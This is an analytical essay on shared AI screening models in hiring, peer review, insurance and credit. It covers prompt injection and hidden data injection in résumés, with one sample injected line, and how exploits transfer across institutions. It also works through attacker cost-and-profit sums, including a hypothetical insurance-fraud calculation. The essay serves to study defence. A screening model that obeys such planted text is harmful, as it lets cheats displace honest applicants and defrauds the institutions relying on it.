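# Shared gatekeeper models and correlated exploitability across institutions

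## Shared screening models and the ways people exploit them

A gatekeeper model is an AI model whose output decides or strongly influences which people, documents or claims get through. Employers use such models to sort job applications, conferences to assess papers, banks to judge credit risk and insurers to pick out doubtful claims. An exploit is a repeatable way to get a better result from a gatekeeper without deserving it. Many of these institutions buy from the same suppliers, and many of the suppliers build on the same few large models, so an exploit that works on one gatekeeper may work on others. Correlated exploitability is the tendency of the same exploit to work on many gatekeepers at the same time.

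A person often still signs off on a decision that a model strongly steers. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published a survey of AI in their sector. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the firms that answered the detailed questions used AI agents to support decisions, while only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Human sign-off protects less than it seems to, because a recruiter who opens only the top forty of two thousand applications, for example, cannot correct a wrong ranking further down the pile.

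### Screening, review and triage

Gatekeepers do three kinds of work, and a cheat wants something different from each.

An employer's screening model marks each application "recommend" or "do not recommend", and recruiters read only the recommended ones. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Where screening uses a cutoff score, applicants who cheat only need to raise their scores enough to pass it. A recruiter then reads their applications, but they still have to get through the interview.

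Review means judging how good something is. A conference might have a model read a submitted paper and produce a score or a written assessment, which the programme committee then weighs. Any increase in the score can help the paper, and a flattering assessment may also sway the people who read it. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) mention authors who in 2025 used text aimed at AI models to manipulate peer review.

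Triage decides what gets human attention first. For example, an insurer's model ranks claims by how suspicious they look, and investigators start at the top. A dishonest claimant wants to rank low, so that the insurer pays before anyone looks at the claim. In a queue for urgent help, a cheat wants to rank high instead. If investigators never open the low-ranked cases, nobody finds out that the exploit worked.

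The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang et al., 2026), a worldwide survey run from the University of Cambridge, found that 58% of financial firms were using or piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for modelling credit risk. Some financial regulators also use AI to screen licence applications.

### From foundation model to institution

A gatekeeper is usually built on a foundation model, a large general model that many firms adapt or call on for their own products. A vendor adds instructions, a scoring rule, an interface and perhaps some data of its own. The institution buys the product, sets its criteria and decides what its staff will see. Some institutions do this without a vendor. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms and 65% of regulators had built internal workflows directly on outside foundation models. Other gatekeepers don't use a foundation model,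 because the vendor trains a smaller model for the one task.

Two institutions can share something at any of four points along the chain:

- **The same model.** Both run an identical system with identical settings. Leaving chance aside, the same submission gets the same result at both.
- **The same vendor.** One company supplies both but adjusts or retrains the model for each client. The two versions may still have in common whatever the vendor built only once, such as the software that turns a document into text.
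- **The same base model under different products.** Two competing vendors send their customers' documents to one foundation model. The buyers see different brands and different scoring scales.
- **The same training data.** Separate developers build separate models, which pick up the same habits from the same examples.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that firms can end up with worse hires when they share an algorithm, even a more accurate one. They used "algorithmic monoculture" only for cases where decision-makers share the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, widened the term to cover systems built in similar ways. The wider sense is more useful here, so algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, and polyculture means that they use different ones. A market with ten brands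 on one base model may behave like a monoculture even though it looks like a polyculture to customers.

Models that share components may fail the same people, but they don't always. The 2022 study tested this link as the "component-sharing hypothesis". Shared training data reliably made failures more uniform. Shared foundation models gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how developers adapted them. Training only a simple classifier on top of an unchanged base model produced more uniform failures than retraining the base model. The models tested, CLIP for images and RoBERTa for text, are small and old by 2026 standards, and nobody in the experiments was trying to cheat. The results are still a good reason not to assume that models have the same weaknesses just because they share components.

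The words monoculture and polyculture come from farming, where planting a single crop species exposes the whole harvest to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) warns against treating that analogy as decisive, because job applicants, unlike crops, compete for a fixed number of places.

### How concentrated the market is

The best figures come from finance, where regulators collect them. In their October 2026 survey of 196 British firms, outside suppliers provided 39% of all reported AI systems, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Among the systems that firms rated most important to their business, the share rose faster, from 35% in 2024 to 53%. The regulators caution that the mix of respondents and the scope of the survey changed between editions, so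 the trend is approximate.

Firms that buy from outside suppliers do not necessarily buy from the same few. The three largest providers of cloud and computing services accounted for 79% of the relationships that firms reported in 2026, but that figure does not show how many firms share a model. Two banks that rent computers from one company will suffer the same outage, but they can run quite different models on those computers, and an exploit depends on the model. Concentration was lower among model providers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the top three at 44% of all the model providers that firms named.

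In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's foundation models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's, with many firms using several. Among regulators, 48% used OpenAI's models and 24% used no foundation model. These figures cover any kind of use, and four of the five most common uses were back-office work. A bank that writes its software with an OpenAI model but scores its loans with something else is counted in the 76%.

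The numbers for hiring are weaker. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues cite a May 2023 count in which over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue. That count is more than three years old, covers customers rather than applicants, and doesn't identify the underlying models. There appears to be no reliable public count of which models are used for screening in peer review, insurance claims and public benefits. No count in any sector seems to trace gatekeeping decisions back to the foundation models behind them.

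Institutions may be unable to supply that information. In the British survey, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed in-house, compared with 24% for systems from outside, and 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms. A firm that switches vendors to differ from its competitors may be unable to tell whether the new product uses a different model from the old one.

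### Three kinds of exploit

Hedden and Raghavan define gaming as improving a score without improving the underlying quality. People have long gamed examinations and credit scores. Models that read free text have made some newer ways of gaming possible.

*Instruction injection* means hiding text in a submission to tell the model what to conclude, such as an unseen line in a résumé saying "this applicant is outstanding". A large language model receives its instructions and the material it has to judge as one run of text, so it can mistake a sentence in the material for an instruction. The exploit therefore works only on gatekeepers that follow written instructions, not on classifiers that score applicants on numbers alone. Instruction-following models are now common, with generative AI making up 56% of the systems reported in the 2026 British survey.

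*Data injection* is hidden content that gives the model false or padded evidence, such as an invisible list of programming languages the applicant never learned. The model follows its owner's instructions but reaches the wrong answer because the evidence is bad. Older software that counts keywords is also vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues examined nearly 200,000 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ and found that over 90% of hidden insertions contained no instruction, which suggests that data injection is the usual form of cheating.

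An applicant can also rewrite an honest cover letter in phrasing that the model tends to score highly, without hiding or falsifying anything. Software that compares the visible page with the text a machine extracts from it can catch both sorts of injection, but it will never flag this letter. Whether the rewrite is an exploit depends on the job. The applicant has shown a real skill if the job calls for clear prose and the new letter is clearer, but the rewrite becomes gaming when the model rewards phrasing that has no bearing on the work.

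Exploits also vary in how much they depend on a particular model. Zhang and colleagues divide the research on prompt injection, their term for both sorts of hidden insertion, into attacks that people write by hand without any one model in mind and attacks that a computer tunes against a specific model. An exploit built for one model transfers if it also works on another. A handwritten attack that relies on a weakness common to most language models may transfer widely, in which case it hardly matters whether two institutions share a supplier. Sharing a supplier matters a great deal if a tuned attack works only on its target, as it may.

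Most applicants cannot tune an application by testing it against the screening model. Zhang and colleagues assume a cheat who knows that automated screening is common but cannot inspect or query the employer's system, and so has to guess what will work. A shared model helps this person because a trick's success at one institution is evidence that it will work at others using the same model.

### Mistakes and exploits

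Much of the writing on monoculture concerns mistakes that nobody intended. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues gave these a measure. Take the share of people whom every model in a group fails, and divide it by the share one would expect if the models failed independently, which is the product of their separate failure rates:

*homogenisation = (observed rate of failure by all models) ÷ (failure rate of model 1 × failure rate of model 2 × …)*

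Suppose three lenders' models each wrongly reject 10% of sound borrowers. If the errors are independent, all three will reject the same sound borrower one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all three actually reject 2% of sound borrowers, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 20, where a ratio of 1 would mean no more overlap than chance would produce. Correlated mistakes like this can occur without an adversary. A similar pattern appears in hiring, where applicants to several employers that used the vendor pymetrics were rejected by all of them more often than independent decisions would predict.

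A correlated exploit is a failure that someone deliberately finds and reuses across institutions. The models accept a person they should have rejected, rather than the reverse. This harms the institutions and, where places are limited, the honest applicants whom the cheat displaces. If five of forty interview places go to people who cheated, five other applicants miss out on interviews.

The larger difference is that a cheat can search for an unusual input on which several models fail together, while the homogenisation ratio averages over people as they happen to arrive. Two models could score close to 1 on ordinary applications and still share a flaw that no ordinary application triggers. Models that reject the same honest people might also react quite differently to planted text. So a finding about correlated mistakes does not establish whether the same exploits work across models, though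 the two often appear in the same argument.

A screening model's mistakes tend to recur at a steady rate until someone changes the model or the applicants change, and testing the model on past cases will usually reveal them. An exploit can appear in none of those cases and then spread as fast as people tell one another about it.

### Three positions

Some people want institutions to run different models, so that a cheat has to find a new exploit for each. Others prefer one well-protected shared system, because a single repair then protects everyone. This system could be an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models into one decision. A third group wants to leave partly to chance which model reads a submission, how scores near the cutoff are decided, or which cases a human audits, so that no exploit works reliably.

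Much of the disagreement is about facts. If exploits transfer easily from model to model, using a variety of models costs money and adds little protection. If vendors take longer to repair a shared model than cheats take to spread an exploit, the defence fails at every institution using it at once. The value of randomness depends on how cheats respond to worse odds, and a person who can send a hundred applications for free may barely notice them. Someone also has to justify subjecting honest applicants near the cutoff to the same randomness.

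People also disagree about what to count. Institutions that use different screening models might suffer more breaches in total, each confined to one institution, while institutions that share one might go years without a breach and then all suffer the same one within a week. Which is worse depends on whether the aim is to reduce the average loss or to avoid many breaches at once.

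## The case that concentration makes each exploit more valuable

People who want institutions to use different screening models argue that an exploit is worth more when it works on more gatekeepers. Finding one takes time and sometimes money, and if most institutions run the same model, a single exploit works at most of them. This argument predates AI screening. It comes from a dispute over Microsoft Windows in the early 2000s, and researchers who studied the economics of online crime later quantified it.

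### The warning about Windows

By one market count, Windows accounted for 94% of US consumer sales in 2002. In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that such dominance put society at risk. They pointed to Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) that had attacked millions of Windows computers. The worms spread fast because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers", nearly all of which had the same flaws.

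A spare copy of a system protects against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that can reach both copies, since both have the same flaw. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted more than one kind of machine and more than one operating system. Similarly, if an employer runs every application through the same screening model twice, an applicant who gets past the first check by cheating will probably get past the second.

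They accepted that a society can protect a few irreplaceable machines, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, by assigning enough skilled people to guard them. They worried more about the many ordinary computers whose owners had no such skill. A small employer that buys a screening product and has no security staff is in much the same position as those owners.

Their main remedy was to cap any one operating system at 50% of the installed base in a government or a critical industry. They did not derive the figure. Two years later Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, cited work by Sean Gorman at George Mason University, who had found that risk rose sharply once a single platform reached 43% of the machines in communication.

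The Windows evidence is suggestive at best. The 2003 report blamed both Microsoft's market share and the complexity of its code, and either could explain the worms. The trade association that published the report had already campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly, though it said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. Geer, at least, thought the vendor didn't matter. "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just as bad," he told the news site that ran *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*.

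Once a cheat works on one employer's screening model, an applicant no longer has to guess what will work at other employers that use the same model. Somebody still has to submit each application, so the exploit doesn't spread by itself as a worm does. In *Generative AI Governance*, Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues explicitly linked hiring to the example of Windows, whose market share gave attackers a reason to invest in finding flaws, and suggested that a few dominant foundation models might do the same. Research on image classifiers offers some support. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) needed more distinct attacks to break a more varied group of models.

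Geer's 2005 article also contains a piece of arithmetic that suits screening rather well. If each of *y* people has a small chance *x* of letting an infection into a firm, the chance that at least one of them does so is

*1 − (1 − x)^y*

Suppose that ten employers each hear from 5,000 different applicants, and that each applicant has a 1 in 7,200 chance of finding a trick that beats the screening model and then telling everyone. If the employers use ten unrelated models, each has an even chance of being exploited, so about five are exploited on average. If they share a model, 50,000 people are in effect searching for the same trick. The chance that at least one of them finds and shares it is 99.9%, and it then works against all ten employers.

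That doubling of the average depends on the applicants being different people. If the same 5,000 people apply to all ten employers and have an independent chance of beating each model, about five employers are exploited on average, whether or not they share a model. Sharing a model then only changes how the outcomes are distributed, because either all ten employers are exploited or none are.

### Attackers who need a profit

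Many attacks that would work never happen, because nobody could make money from them. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, put this as a condition on anyone who attacks for money. The average gain *G* from an attempt, counting the failures, has to exceed the cost *C*:

*E(G) − C > 0*

The cost of an attack includes finding suitable victims and turning access into cash. Stolen bank passwords, for instance, are worth far less than the account balances they give access to, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover the fraud.

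Herley then divided attacks by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, such as phishing, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, an attacker with the infrastructure in place pays about the same to send ten million messages as five million. Most types of attack don't scale because they need separate work on each victim. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley concluded that such attacks make sense only against unusually valuable targets, so most people never face them.

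A trick that a cheat can paste into any application is scalable if the gatekeepers respond to it in the same way, as they do when institutions share a model. If every institution has its own model, the cheat has to do separate work for each, and attacks that don't scale are rarely profitable.

Herley's collaboration with Dinei Florêncio, also of Microsoft Research, comes closest to an economic argument for polyculture. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), set out to explain why most internet users come to no harm even though they ignore most security advice. A mass attacker's profit, in their model, is

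*(1 − chance that a later check stops the fraud) × (sum over all users of chance of success × gain) − cost of reaching them all*

Their best-known example is the person who uses a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, 1% have a dog's name that a program can find online, and 1% have a bank username that it can find. An attacker then gets into one account per million people attacked. Finding these accounts costs more than they contain, even though they are easy to get into.

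It follows that how common a weakness is matters more than how severe it is. Florêncio and Herley wrote that users can all be careless "so long as they are sloppy in different ways". By this reasoning, ten mediocre screening models might attract less cheating than one good model, which is a stronger claim than the one in the report on Windows.

This argument holds only while attackers can't tell who has which weakness. Herley calculated that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed, the attacker needs a visible sign that is 500 times more common among good targets than among everyone else. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, showed that as victims get rarer, the share of them that anyone can attack at a profit drops dramatically. Screening models are easier to identify than such victims. An applicant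 may be able to read the vendor's name on the application page, and a model with a 10% share is a thousand times more common than Herley's one in 10,000.

### When a minority system becomes worth attacking

Adam O'Donnell, then at the security firm Cloudmark, put market share itself into the equation. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when criminals would turn to Apple's Macs. He assumed that everyone else runs antivirus software that stops 80% of new malware, that Mac users run none, and that every computer is worth the same amount *v* to an attacker. If *f* is the share of computers that are not Macs, the two targets are equally attractive when

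*(1 − 0.8) × f × v = (1 − f) × v*

The *v* cancels, giving *f* = 5/6, so Macs should become the better target once they pass one sixth of the market, or about 16.7%.

In April 2012 the Flashback trojan infected around 700,000 Macs. Macs then made up about 11% of computers, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). The attack came sooner than O'Donnell had predicted, which he attributed to antivirus software improving more than he expected and making Windows a poorer target. An article carried by the Apple news site MacSurfer reran his equation with a detection rate of 93%, the worst result in a recent test, and got a market share threshold of 6.5%.

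The revised figure fits less well than it seems to, because Macs had passed 6.5% years earlier without any comparable outbreak. O'Donnell acknowledged leaving out the cost of learning to attack a new system, which may explain the delay. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reported that criminals could buy ready-made Windows malware on a black market but had to build their own tools to attack Macs. It also quoted an expert who saw no big difference in security between recent versions of the two systems, which suggests that much of the Macs' earlier safety came from their scarcity. Still, the evidence is limited to one outbreak and an equation whose main input changed after the event.

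When the targets are screening models, the equation partly supports both sides. Scarcity protects the users of a minority model, but how much depends on the model everyone else uses. Suppose 80% of institutions run a popular model and 20% run a rival. The rival becomes the better target once the popular model is less than a quarter as easy to beat. Good defences on the popular model would therefore push cheats towards the others.

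### The attacker's sum

O'Donnell's criminals had to choose one system or the other, because a Windows virus won't run on a Mac. Someone with a trick for fooling screening models can send it to every institution and see what happens. It will work often where the institution uses the model it was built for, and less often elsewhere. The profit from doing this is

*N × ([s × q + (1 − s) × q′] × v − c) − F*

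where

- *N* is the number of institutions;
- *s* is the share of them that use the target model;
- *q* is the chance of success at those institutions and *q′* the chance at the rest;
- *v* is the gain from each success;
- *c* is the cost of each attempt;
- *F* is the cost of finding the exploit in the first place.

Suppose a fraudster files one small false claim with each of 100 insurers. Each claim costs $20 to file and pays $500 if it succeeds. Finding wording that gets past the target model costs $10,000. Claims with that wording succeed 60% of the time at insurers using that model and 10% elsewhere.

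If ten of the insurers use the model, the average success rate is 15%. Each claim brings in $75 on average and nets $55, so 100 claims net $5,500, which is $4,500 less than the search cost. If fifty insurers use the model, the average success rate is 35%, the claims net $15,500, and the fraudster makes $5,500 after the search cost. The fraudster breaks even when 28% of the insurers use the model.

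| Share using the target model | Profit if 10% of claims succeed elsewhere | Profit if 30% succeed elsewhere | Profit for a copycat with no search cost (10% elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$4,500 | $4,500 | $5,500 |
| 28% | $0 | $7,200 | $10,000 |
| 50% | $5,500 | $10,500 | $15,500 |
| 100% | $18,000 | $18,000 | $28,000 |

These figures are invented, so 28% has no more authority than the 50% cap of 2003, but they show how the answer changes with the inputs. Each additional ten insurers on the shared model are worth $2,500 to the fraudster, an amount that depends on the gap between *q* and *q′*. In the third column, where the exploit works 30% of the time on other models, ten more insurers add only $1,500 and the attack is profitable at any share. With these costs, no amount of variety makes the attack unprofitable once *q′* exceeds 24%, though fewer claims get through than under a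 single model. The case for diversity as a deterrent therefore depends heavily on how often exploits transfer in practice.

If exploits rarely transfer between models, the case is strong. Suppose the 100 insurers use ten models, with ten insurers on each, and the fraudster wants a 60% success rate at every insurer. The fraudster then needs ten searches, which cost $100,000 in total, to earn $28,000 from the claims. If all the insurers share one model, a single $10,000 search earns the same $28,000, even though that model is no easier to fool than any of the ten.

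The gain from each claim and the cost of each attempt can matter as much as market share. In Florêncio and Herley's equation, a later check, such as a bank's fraud detection, reduces all of the attacker's winnings by the same proportion. If investigators catch three in five of the false claims that the model lets through, the expected gain from each drops from $500 to $200, and the fraudster breaks even only if all 100 insurers use the same model. The cost of an attempt should include the risk of punishment. At $100 an attempt and a 50% share, the fraudster loses $2,500 by filing everywhere but breaks even by filing only with the fifty insurers that use the target model, so knowing which insurers use it is worth $2,500.

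The formula also gives every success the same value, which is wrong for a job applicant. A person can take only one job, so a tenth interview is worth much less than the first. Someone who sells the exploit to other applicants keeps gaining, because each new customer pays. Concentration therefore probably benefits sellers and repeat fraudsters more than it benefits an applicant who wants one job.

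### Once other people have the exploit

Computer criminals can also copy one another, but they still have to break in, find something of value and sell it without getting caught. An applicant who copies a screening trick can skip those steps because the reward is the interview or the payment itself. The copycat also has no search cost, so with only 10% of insurers on the target model, the attack that would have cost its discoverer $4,500 earns a copycat $5,500 (last column of the table).

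Copycats are a problem for the diversity argument. A copycat makes money whenever the average success rate exceeds the cost of an attempt divided by the gain, which is 4% in the example. Diversity can hardly push the success rate that low unless exploits almost never transfer. It can discourage the first search, leaving nothing to copy, but only if the would-be discoverer is looking for profit. A hobbyist or researcher may find an exploit and publish it out of interest, and copycats can then use it without doing the search themselves.

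The trick then becomes less valuable to each attacker as more attackers use it. Florêncio and Herley noticed this with passwords. If a simple guess opens an account, it works for everyone who tries it, so *m* attackers have to share what one could have taken alone. In their dog's-name example, adding 100 rivals cut the expected return by a further factor of 100.

Screening with a fixed number of places works in a similar way. Say an employer will interview 40 people, and a trick puts anyone who uses it at the top of the ranking. If 40 applicants use it, they all get interviews. If 80 use it, each has a one in two chance, and with 400 users the chance is one in ten. These falling odds don't help honest applicants, who get no interviews once 40 people use the trick and so have a strong reason to use it too.

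Where the gatekeeper applies a fixed cutoff and places are unlimited, an exploit doesn't directly lose value when more people copy it. An insurer, for example, doesn't limit how many small claims it pays. The exploit keeps its full value until the insurer notices the losses and changes something, which wide use makes more likely. Herley similarly argued that mass attacks in general are so visible that they alert both defenders and rival attackers. Sharing a model may therefore shorten an exploit's life even though it makes the exploit more valuable while it works.

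A quick response doesn't necessarily fix the problem. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models populations of lenders and loan applicants that keep adapting to each other. Lenders choose a low, medium or high bar. Applicants who couldn't repay can improve their finances at a high cost or fake them at a low cost, while those who could repay can leave their applications alone or pay to strengthen them. The strategies that work best become more common over time.

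In the baseline version, a medium bar lets the fakers in, and a high bar admits only sound applicants who have paid to look even better. Lenders tend to drift towards the high bar, so other people's faking hurts honest borrowers. Couto and colleagues also found that faster retraining can lead to a state in which gaming by unqualified applicants prevails. Detecting fakes better and telling rejected applicants what they could genuinely improve both helped. The result is purely mathematical and does not involve a shared model, but it suggests that an exploit can keep doing harm after its users have stopped gaining much from it, because everyone then faces stricter demands.

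### Gaming one test or improving for all of them

So far the cheat has been choosing between cheating and doing nothing, but most applicants can also get better at the job. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled that choice in 2020. As Hedden and Raghavan summarise the model, people divide their effort among activities to score as well as they can. Gaming an evaluation raises the score on that evaluation by a lot and does nothing for the others, while real improvement raises the score on every evaluation, but by less. Gaming is therefore most effective when there is only one evaluation.

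Suppose, hypothetically, that a week spent gaming one model adds 10 points to an applicant's score from that model, while a week spent learning the work adds 4 points to their score from every model. If all employers use the same model, gaming adds 10 points and learning adds 4. With five unrelated models, gaming still adds 10 points in total, but learning adds 20. Learning adds more than gaming once there are at least three models.

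This argument for diversity goes further than the attacker's calculation, in which diversity could at best make cheating unprofitable. Here diversity also makes honest effort the better investment, so employers get more capable applicants as well as fewer dishonest ones.

Transfer weakens this argument too. If a trick built for one model has 30% of its effect on the other four, gaming adds 22 points in total and again beats learning. The comparison also assumes that applicants care about their total across all employers. Hedden and Raghavan reply that someone who needs only one offer might do better to game a single firm's algorithm.

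### Cheaper searches

The argument above assumes that a search costs $10,000, but AI is making searches cheaper. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that language models were not yet as good as expert humans at finding flaws in software, but would be very useful for common attacks on a scale that human labour had made uneconomic. Mistakes don't matter much in these attacks, because if a model reports nonexistent flaws in 10% of cases, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. Models have become far more capable since then, so the comparison with experts is out of date, but the point about mistakes still holds.

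By October 2026, researchers were automating the search for shared weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a procedure to find one input that breaks as many models in a group as possible, set those models aside and repeat the search on the rest. The procedure requires access to the models' inner workings, which an applicant facing a commercial product doesn't have. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what it costs an outsider with an AI agent to find an exploit against a working screening system.

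Concentration probably makes exploits easier to find as well as more rewarding. A cheat who can't query an employer's system can still practise on a publicly available model. If most screening products use one of a few well-known foundation models, this practice is a fair guide to what will work on the employer's system. It is much less useful against a vendor's own small model that nobody outside the company can use.

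AI also reduces the work each attempt takes. Herley's distinction between scalable and targeted attacks assumed that a person had to tailor each targeted attack. When a language model can adapt a false claim to each insurer for pennies, some targeted attacks become scalable, and the need for separate work on each victim offers less protection.

Both changes weaken diversity as a deterrent. With 10% of insurers on the target model, the fraudster's original attack pays if the search costs less than $5,500. Below $2,500, building a separate exploit for each additional model also pays. If a search costs $1,000, ten exploits for ten models cost $10,000 and the fraudster makes $18,000, the same as from a single shared model at the old price. A single shared model at the new price would yield $27,000. Spreading insurers across ten models would therefore still reduce the fraudster's profit by $9,000,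 but it would no longer deter the fraud.

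## The case that one shared model can be defended better than many

Ten insurers that use ten different models have ten models to test, monitor and repair. People who favour a shared model argue that one well-funded team can do this work better than ten small ones, and that this matters more than making cheats search for weaknesses in several models. They also doubt that using different models discourages gaming as much as supporters of that approach expect.

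### Gaming when every firm has its own model

In the earlier example, a week of gaming added 10 points at one employer, while a week of learning added 4 at each of the five, for a larger total of 20. But suppose the applicant is 8 points below the cutoff everywhere and has only a week. Learning leaves them 4 points short at all five employers, while gaming gets them an interview at one. Hedden and Raghavan think polyculture might still encourage gaming because of cases like this.

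Applicants can also get ahead by sending more applications. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled a job market in which firms see only an estimate of each applicant's true value, with a random error. When firms share an algorithm, they all see the same estimate, so an applicant gets a job only if that estimate is above the cutoff. When every firm has its own algorithm, the errors are independent and only the applicant's highest estimate has to be above the cutoff, so each extra application adds another chance of an error in the applicant's favour.

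Suppose a weak applicant has a 5% chance of getting past any one model. If all employers share a model, the chance stays at 5% however many the applicant tries. If twenty employers use independent models, the chance of getting past at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). Peng and Garg's analysis assumes a fixed number of jobs, so the cutoff is higher when employers use different models, and people who apply to only a few places fare worse.

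Those people are often poorer. Peng and Garg cite application fees of up to $100 at US colleges. In 2021–22 figures they cite from the Common Application, a form many of those colleges accept, students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

A cheat with an unreliable trick benefits when institutions use different models, because a trick that fails on one model may work on the next. If every institution uses the same model, a trick that fails once will probably fail everywhere. Someone with money can also build several exploits. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of a country where half the colleges accept one admissions test and half accept another. A student who can afford to prepare for both can compete in two separate pools, an advantage that mostly disappears once every college accepts either test.

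Peng and Garg did not conclude that firms should share an algorithm. In their model, firms hire better people under polyculture when everyone sends the same number of applications. With enough firms, almost everyone hired is among the best applicants, even if each firm's own evaluation is much less accurate than the shared one. This result assumes that very large errors are rare. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Peng and Garg later showed that when large errors are common enough, a polyculture of many firms does no better than picking applicants at random. A successful exploit is a large error unrelated to merit, so widespread cheating might remove much of polyculture's advantage. That is a guess, since Peng and Garg did not model cheating.

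### One ensemble for everyone

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that employers could combine their algorithms into a single ensemble and all use it. Suppose the ensemble averages the scores from five models. A week spent gaming one of them now adds only 2 points to the average, while a week of learning still adds 4. The applicant who was 8 points short can close the gap with two weeks of learning or four weeks of gaming, so learning is the better choice even for someone who wants only one job.

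This advantage could disappear if gaming transfers between models. At the 30% transfer assumed earlier, a week of gaming adds 4.4 points to the average, more than learning does. The advantage also depends on how the ensemble combines the scores. Hedden and Raghavan describe another version that gives each candidate the highest score from any of the models, which would match polyculture's accuracy in Peng and Garg's market. A cheat could get past that version everywhere by fooling just one of its models.

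*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), an early version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of gaming, concludes that no scoring rule can reward honest work if applicants can score higher by moving effort from that work into something the evaluator doesn't want. An ensemble helps only if gaming all its models is harder than improving.

Hedden and Raghavan tested ensembles in simulated job markets with 1,000 candidates and no cheating. Firms sharing an ensemble hired the best people, firms using different algorithms (polyculture) came close behind, and firms sharing an ordinary algorithm were further back. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone would build the shared ensemble. One firm's algorithm might use a personality test and another's might use social media posts, and a central developer may not find it worthwhile to collect both.

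They write that the relationship between monoculture and gaming "cannot be reduced to a single directional statement", since a shared algorithm may be easy to game if it is simple and hard to game if it is sophisticated. They also don't claim that monoculture is always better. They think polyculture makes better use of information than a single ordinary algorithm of the same quality.

### What the software debate concluded

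In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. It asked two computer scientists at Cornell University, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, to gather experts and assess the risk. Their findings appear in Schneider's *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), which divides attacks by who introduced the weakness:

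- **Configuration attacks** exploit the way an administrator or user set up a machine.
- **Technology attacks** exploit a flaw that the software's developer left in it.
- **Trust attacks** exploit the trust that machines on the same network place in one another.

A monoculture protects well against configuration attacks, because experts can work out one safe setup and lock it down on every machine. When every machine is different, somebody will almost certainly configure one of them incorrectly. The experts believed configuration attacks were the most common kind, though they had seen no data.

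A monoculture does worst against technology attacks, since one flaw exposes every machine. The experts expected attackers to turn to these attacks once the easier targets had gone. They recommended automated diversity, in which each computer randomly rearranges details such as where a program keeps its data in memory. The program works as before, but an attack that depends on those details usually crashes it instead of taking control. This protection is probabilistic, and a crash is itself harmful if people need the machine. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that a monoculture combined with automated diversity was "a very sensible defense".

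Much of this applies to screening. An employer that connects a foundation model to its inbox has to keep applicants' text separate from its own instructions and decide what recruiters will see. A vendor's specialists can set this up well once for all their customers. But a good setup doesn't remove weaknesses in the model itself, and employers that share a model share those weaknesses. The nearest equivalent of automated diversity would be to vary the model or its instructions at random, so Birman and Schneider's full recommendation partly supports randomness.

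Their point about trust applies less well here. When machines on a network trust each other, diversity helps the attacker, who can break into the weakest machine and reach the others from there. Something similar could happen if a lender accepted customers because a partner bank had already checked them. But most employers don't rely on each other's screening, so fooling one doesn't help an applicant with the next.

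Bruce Schneier was one of the seven specialists who wrote the 2003 warning about Windows, but he later found three flaws in it. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their other defences, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought the warning understated the difficulty of diversity, since staff who look after two systems may know neither of them well. Finally, he argued that two systems are little better than one, because diversity in biology comes from hundreds of varieties.

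He still thought monoculture was dangerous. His objections matter for screening because institutions can choose from only a few leading foundation models, and a small employer is unlikely to have the staff to protect even one of them.

### What a large vendor can afford

Testing a model costs about the same whether it has one customer or a hundred. Suppose 100 institutions can each spend $20,000 a year on testing. Each could hire a specialist for a few weeks, but their combined $2 million would fund a permanent team that attacks a shared model all year and tests every new version before release. This benefit depends on the vendor spending the money on testing, which customers who rely on its assurances can't easily verify.

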